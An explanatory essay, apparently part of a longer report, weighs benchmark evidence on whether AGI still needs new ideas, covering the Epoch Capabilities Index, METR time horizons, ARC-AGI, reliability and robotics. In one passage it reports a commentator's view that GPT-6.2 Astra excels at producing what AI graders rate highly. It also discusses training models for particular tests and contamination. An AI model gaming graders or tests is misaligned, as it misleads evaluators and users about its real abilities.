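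The best guides to how many new ideas AGI still needs would be forecasters who predict both successes and failures and are usually right. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions such as the programming test, and then examine their views on other topics. The panel began only in 2025, so most of its long-range questions won't be resolved for years.

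## What measurements of current systems show about a plateau

The two broadest measures of AI capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, had not levelled off by late 2026, and both had risen faster since 2024 than before. This is good evidence against a plateau on the kinds of task they cover. It is weaker evidence about whether AGI still needs new ideas, because a model can improve at hundreds of tasks without gaining an ability that AGI requires.

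### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models then score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using the scores of models tested on several of them to work out which are harder.

The index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *k*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The values of *C*, *D* and *k* are the ones that best fit all the known scores.

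Suppose, with invented numbers, that *k* is 0.2 for two benchmarks. Model A scores 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. Model B has taken only the hard one and scores 60%, which puts it about 9 points ahead of A on the index. The formula predicts that B would score 98% on the easy one. B's lead over A is therefore 40 percentage points on the hard benchmark but only 8 on the easy one, so progress looks slow on a benchmark that is nearly saturated.

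GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and has since risen by about 14 or 15 points a year. At that pace, the top score on a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2 rises from 5% to 95% in about two years.

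OpenAI released its first model with reasoning training in September 2024, so that training probably explains part of the faster growth. If so, the present pace depends partly on a fairly recent idea, and growth could slow once developers have got most of what they can from it. The index showed no sign of such a slowdown by late 2026.

A single number also doesn't show differences between subjects. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Abilities that the 41 benchmarks don't test have no effect on the index.

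### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on each task, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans took. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR calculates the 80% horizon the same way.

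A simplified curve shows how the 50% and 80% horizons are related. On this curve, a model's odds of success equal 16 divided by the number of hours a task takes a person. The odds are 1 to 1 on 16-hour tasks, so the model succeeds half the time. It succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, where the odds are 4 to 1, and 20% of the time on 64-hour tasks, where they are 1 to 4. Its 50% horizon is therefore 16 hours and its 80% horizon is four hours.

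A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the odds vary from task to task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | Capabilities Index | 50% time horizon |
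|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | About a work week |

The first three horizons come from the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), which also explains why the newest values are uncertain. METR can measure a model's horizon accurately only if its tests include many tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the interval spans about 15 months of progress.

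In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its researchers then added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That rate is consistent with the rise from GPT-5 to Astra in the table. But the human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so the latest values are less certain than those for 2023 or 2024.

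Nathan Witkin objects to METR's measurements as a whole in *Against the METR graph*, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed only a small, unrepresentative group of people. If those people took twice as long as a typical expert on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the proportional error grew with the length of the task. That is possible, because METR's testers know less about a project than the people who normally work on it, and such knowledge may matter more in long projects. But this alone seems unlikely to make a plateau look like a rise from four minutes to a week.

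### Signs of faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest claim of acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and examined test scores for models the public had not seen. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, their best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. They thought that a new research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but that this could not explain why it had lasted.

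Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) wrote that the report "is missing too much". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that evidence from the public models alone would also fit a single jump in early 2026, with no change of pace before or after it.

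Even the low end of METR's range is faster than the earlier pace, so the dispute is about whether progress has accelerated and why. But METR's estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure, and most of the remaining gaps are in other kinds of work.

### ARC-AGI, a test designed to defeat scale

ARC-AGI was meant to show whether new ideas are needed, unlike the two general measures, which show how quickly models are improving. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so he wanted problems where memorised knowledge would be of little use.

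Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might fill every closed shape with yellow, or move each object down until it meets another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy.

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a competition with more than a million dollars in prizes. They said that progress towards AGI had stalled and that new ideas were needed. Explaining his reasoning to Dwarkesh Patel that month, Chollet described a language model as a large store of patterns and small programs learned from text. Scaling adds more of them, he argued, which raises scores on familiar tasks, but solving an unfamiliar puzzle requires putting together a program that is not in the store.

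The evidence at the time supported his view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, although developers were using far more computing power for training by then. Then, in December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much computing power on its answers.

ARC Prize released a harder set of grid puzzles in March 2025. A year later it released version 3, which uses short games instead. The player has to discover each game's rules and goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. The table gives some of the scores ARC Prize has reported.

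| Version | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Spring 2025 | o3 | About 3% |
| 2 | July 2025 | Grok 4 | 16% |
| 2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
| 2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3, Standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| 3, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

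The last two rows are for the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses (the software around the model). The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models, and ARC Prize uses its result to compare them. The Provider Adapter harness also lets the model use OpenAI's own tools for managing what stays in its context window during a long game. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher figure and claims that the model "saturates" the test. The like-for-like rise in 2026 was therefore from 0.5% to 62.7%, which is still very large for six months.

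ARC Prize doesn't consider even a score of 99.9% proof of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, while the real world is much less predictable. But Astra needed an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, so it wasn't simply trying everything until something worked.

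### Were Chollet and Knoop wrong?

Chollet and Knoop have a good defence on version 1. Four years of larger models had raised the score by five percentage points, and reasoning training then raised it by more than 70 in a few months. Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and wrote that nobody could have got the same result by giving GPT-4 more computing power. If reasoning training counts as a new idea, then the new idea that he and Knoop had said was needed arrived within six months of their announcement.

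Supporters of scaling can answer that o3 was still a large language model. Chollet had expected the solution to combine deep learning with an explicit search through possible programs, and many sceptics expected something even less like existing systems. OpenAI instead applied reinforcement learning, an old method, to a familiar kind of model. Even if an idea was missing, it was much closer to existing methods than talk of stalled progress had suggested.

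Results on the later versions of the ARC benchmark are harder for sceptics to explain. When ARC Prize introduced version 2, it argued that scaling up existing reasoning methods would not be enough to solve it efficiently. Scores rose from 3% to 77% within a year, and scores on version 3 then made a similar rise in less time. No company has announced a change in method over that period as large as the introduction of reasoning training. The simplest explanation is that more reasoning training, better base models and better harnesses were enough to produce these gains.

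That explanation is uncertain for two reasons. Companies publish little about how they train their best models, so one of them could have had an important idea and kept it secret. Developers can also generate thousands of puzzles and games similar to those in ARC and train models on them, since a computer can check the answers. A model trained that way might have learned to solve ARC-like problems without becoming equally good at other unfamiliar ones.

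In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus credits much of the recent improvement in AI to tools such as code interpreters and harnesses, rather than to larger models. The gap between the harnesses supports his point, since better software around the model made a very large difference to Astra's score. But engineers built that software with ordinary methods, so it is a poor example of a missing breakthrough.

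Overall, the ARC-AGI results support the claim that scaling up pretraining would not have been enough. They give much less support to the claim that several more ideas of that size are still missing, because AI systems have largely solved two tests that ARC Prize built to expose the need for such an idea, and they did so without one.

### Reliability and unfinished work

Reliability is the easiest remaining gap to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours in early 2026, and its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. On the simplified curve described earlier, such a model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

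The 80% horizon has been growing at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, so reliability is improving too. If both keep doubling at the same rate, the 80% horizon will reach any given length two doublings after the 50% horizon does. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of about seven months, which looks more like an engineering problem than a sign of a missing idea. METR expects a similar trend at higher levels of reliability, but nobody has measured it.

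Another way to test reliability is to give a model the same questions several times. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt could be anything from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them wrong only once in five. Users could learn to avoid questions the model always gets wrong, but occasional errors on questions it usually gets right are harder to guard against.

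Many tests also give credit for partly finished work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each 65% of the time. It earns 65% of the credit on average, but if the failures are independent, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, as an employee would. The two best averaged 65% of the available marks in October. In November, Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two that by then led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

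OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can carry out long tasks with ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it, at about 40 minutes a task. By November, Anthropic reported 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The two versions may differ in difficulty, and both figures come from the companies that sell the models. For a business that wants to hand over a whole job, the share of tasks completed without error matters more than an average score.

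### Judgement and everyday research

Models have improved least, compared with people, on work that can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work in METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

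In mathematics, by contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported in November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, a model has helped solve a problem that generations of mathematicians could not. However, the problem had already been posed and a computer could check the answer, whereas METR's models had to decide what was worth measuring.

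In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes a similar imbalance in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he says solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. He also thinks it is very good at producing what AI graders rate highly. That could be a side effect of training on automatic grades, and if so, more of it might make the problem worse. However, his evidence is a collection of users' opinions, and other recent models have had better reviews.

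Companies' records of their own work are the most direct challenge to the general measures. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often its agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. Ramez Naam read the trend as flat. After OpenAI extended the figures in November, he described growth from June to October as far slower than METR's chart would predict.

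Naam estimates that at 80% success the agents handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from the Capabilities Index to METR's scale gives much longer horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times).

Part of that gap was predictable. METR's times are for people new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

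The slow growth is harder to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. If they gave agents only routine 15-minute jobs in January but trusted them with difficult ones by October, the success rate on 15-minute jobs could stay at 80% even though the agents had improved a great deal. OpenAI could test this by giving January's tasks to October's model. Until someone does, the figures are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do unsupervised in real research, but weak evidence that the agents have stopped improving.

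### Learning after deployment

Neither of the general measures tests whether a model can learn a job. METR compares models with people who have little or no background in the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer. After six months, the employee will know the project well and work much faster. A model that matched the employee on the first day may still be at the same level, unless its developer retrains it or its harness gives it good notes.

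ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, because a player has to learn the rules of each game while playing. Astra's results show that current models can learn quickly within a single session, but this learning stays in the context window, so it is not continual learning. The difference between the two harnesses shows how much the result depends on managing the context window well.

A proper test of continual learning would take months. Researchers would give a model and a new employee the same job, correct their mistakes in the same way, and compare how much each improved and whether either forgot earlier lessons. Current scores therefore provide less evidence about continual learning than about any other gap.

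### Robots

Physical tasks are still a clear weakness of language models, but that has been changing fast since the autumn of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares robot-control systems using ratings like those in chess, which give the odds that one system will outscore another. Until September, the leading system's odds of outscoring the best system of October 2024 doubled about every five months. Since then they have doubled about every five weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's odds are now about 100 to 1.

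General-purpose language models, which control robots by writing code, hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. On a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released about ten weeks earlier, scored 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

Because the newest models are much better at robot work than their coding scores would predict, Playground believes that the companies have started training their models for it. If so, extra training is closing part of a gap that LeCun attributes to the lack of a proper world model. Playground admits that public results cannot confirm the cause. It also sells robot evaluations, so it benefits if the subject seems urgent.

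On the hardest tasks with real robots, the best language model finishes only one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground calculates that the model would finish about nine in ten within a year if progress continues at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. Three months of data are not enough to choose between those forecasts.

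Narrow physical jobs are further along. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is still one failure in every 25 attempts, which could be too many on a busy line unless the robot can notice and correct its mistakes.

### What benchmarks cannot settle

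Some rising scores do not reflect rising ability. If a test's questions appear in a model's training data, the model can memorize the answers, a problem called contamination. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI checked for this by writing more than 1,000 new school mathematics problems in the style of a popular benchmark. Several models did clearly worse on the new problems, but the leading models did about equally well on both the old and new ones. Contamination was therefore real, but it did not explain the best results. Developers can also train a model for a particular kind of test without using its questions, which Hong and colleagues compare to coaching a pupil for a college entrance exam. This is harder to detect because testing the model on new questions of the same kind won't reveal it.

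Faulty tasks can distort a trend in either direction. If one in ten official answers is wrong, a perfect model will score about 90% and stay there, which looks like a plateau. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. OpenAI scored 98% on the hardest tier of the corrected version.

Saturation also hides progress. When a model scores 98% on a test, even a much better successor can score at most two points higher. Developers and researchers respond by writing harder tests, on which the same models begin with low scores. A person could therefore conclude from the old tests alone that progress has stopped, or from the newest alone that models can do almost nothing.

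Even an accurate score may not measure the distance to AGI. Playground's ratings are the clearest example, since a system can be a hundred times as likely to beat an older one as to lose to it and still fail nine in ten of the hardest tasks. *AI Measurement Science* argues more generally that average accuracy on a set of questions reveals little about why a model succeeds or how far its ability extends beyond the test. Researchers also build most tests around work that is easy to grade.

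A rising benchmark curve also cannot show what caused the rise. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, doubt that benchmark curves can settle whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget". The index would rise in the same way whether a company had spent ten times as much on reasoning training or had found a better method and kept it secret. Telling these apart takes controlled experiments like those that compared the transformer with the LSTM. Only the companies that built the leading models of 2026 could run such experiments on them, and they have not published any.
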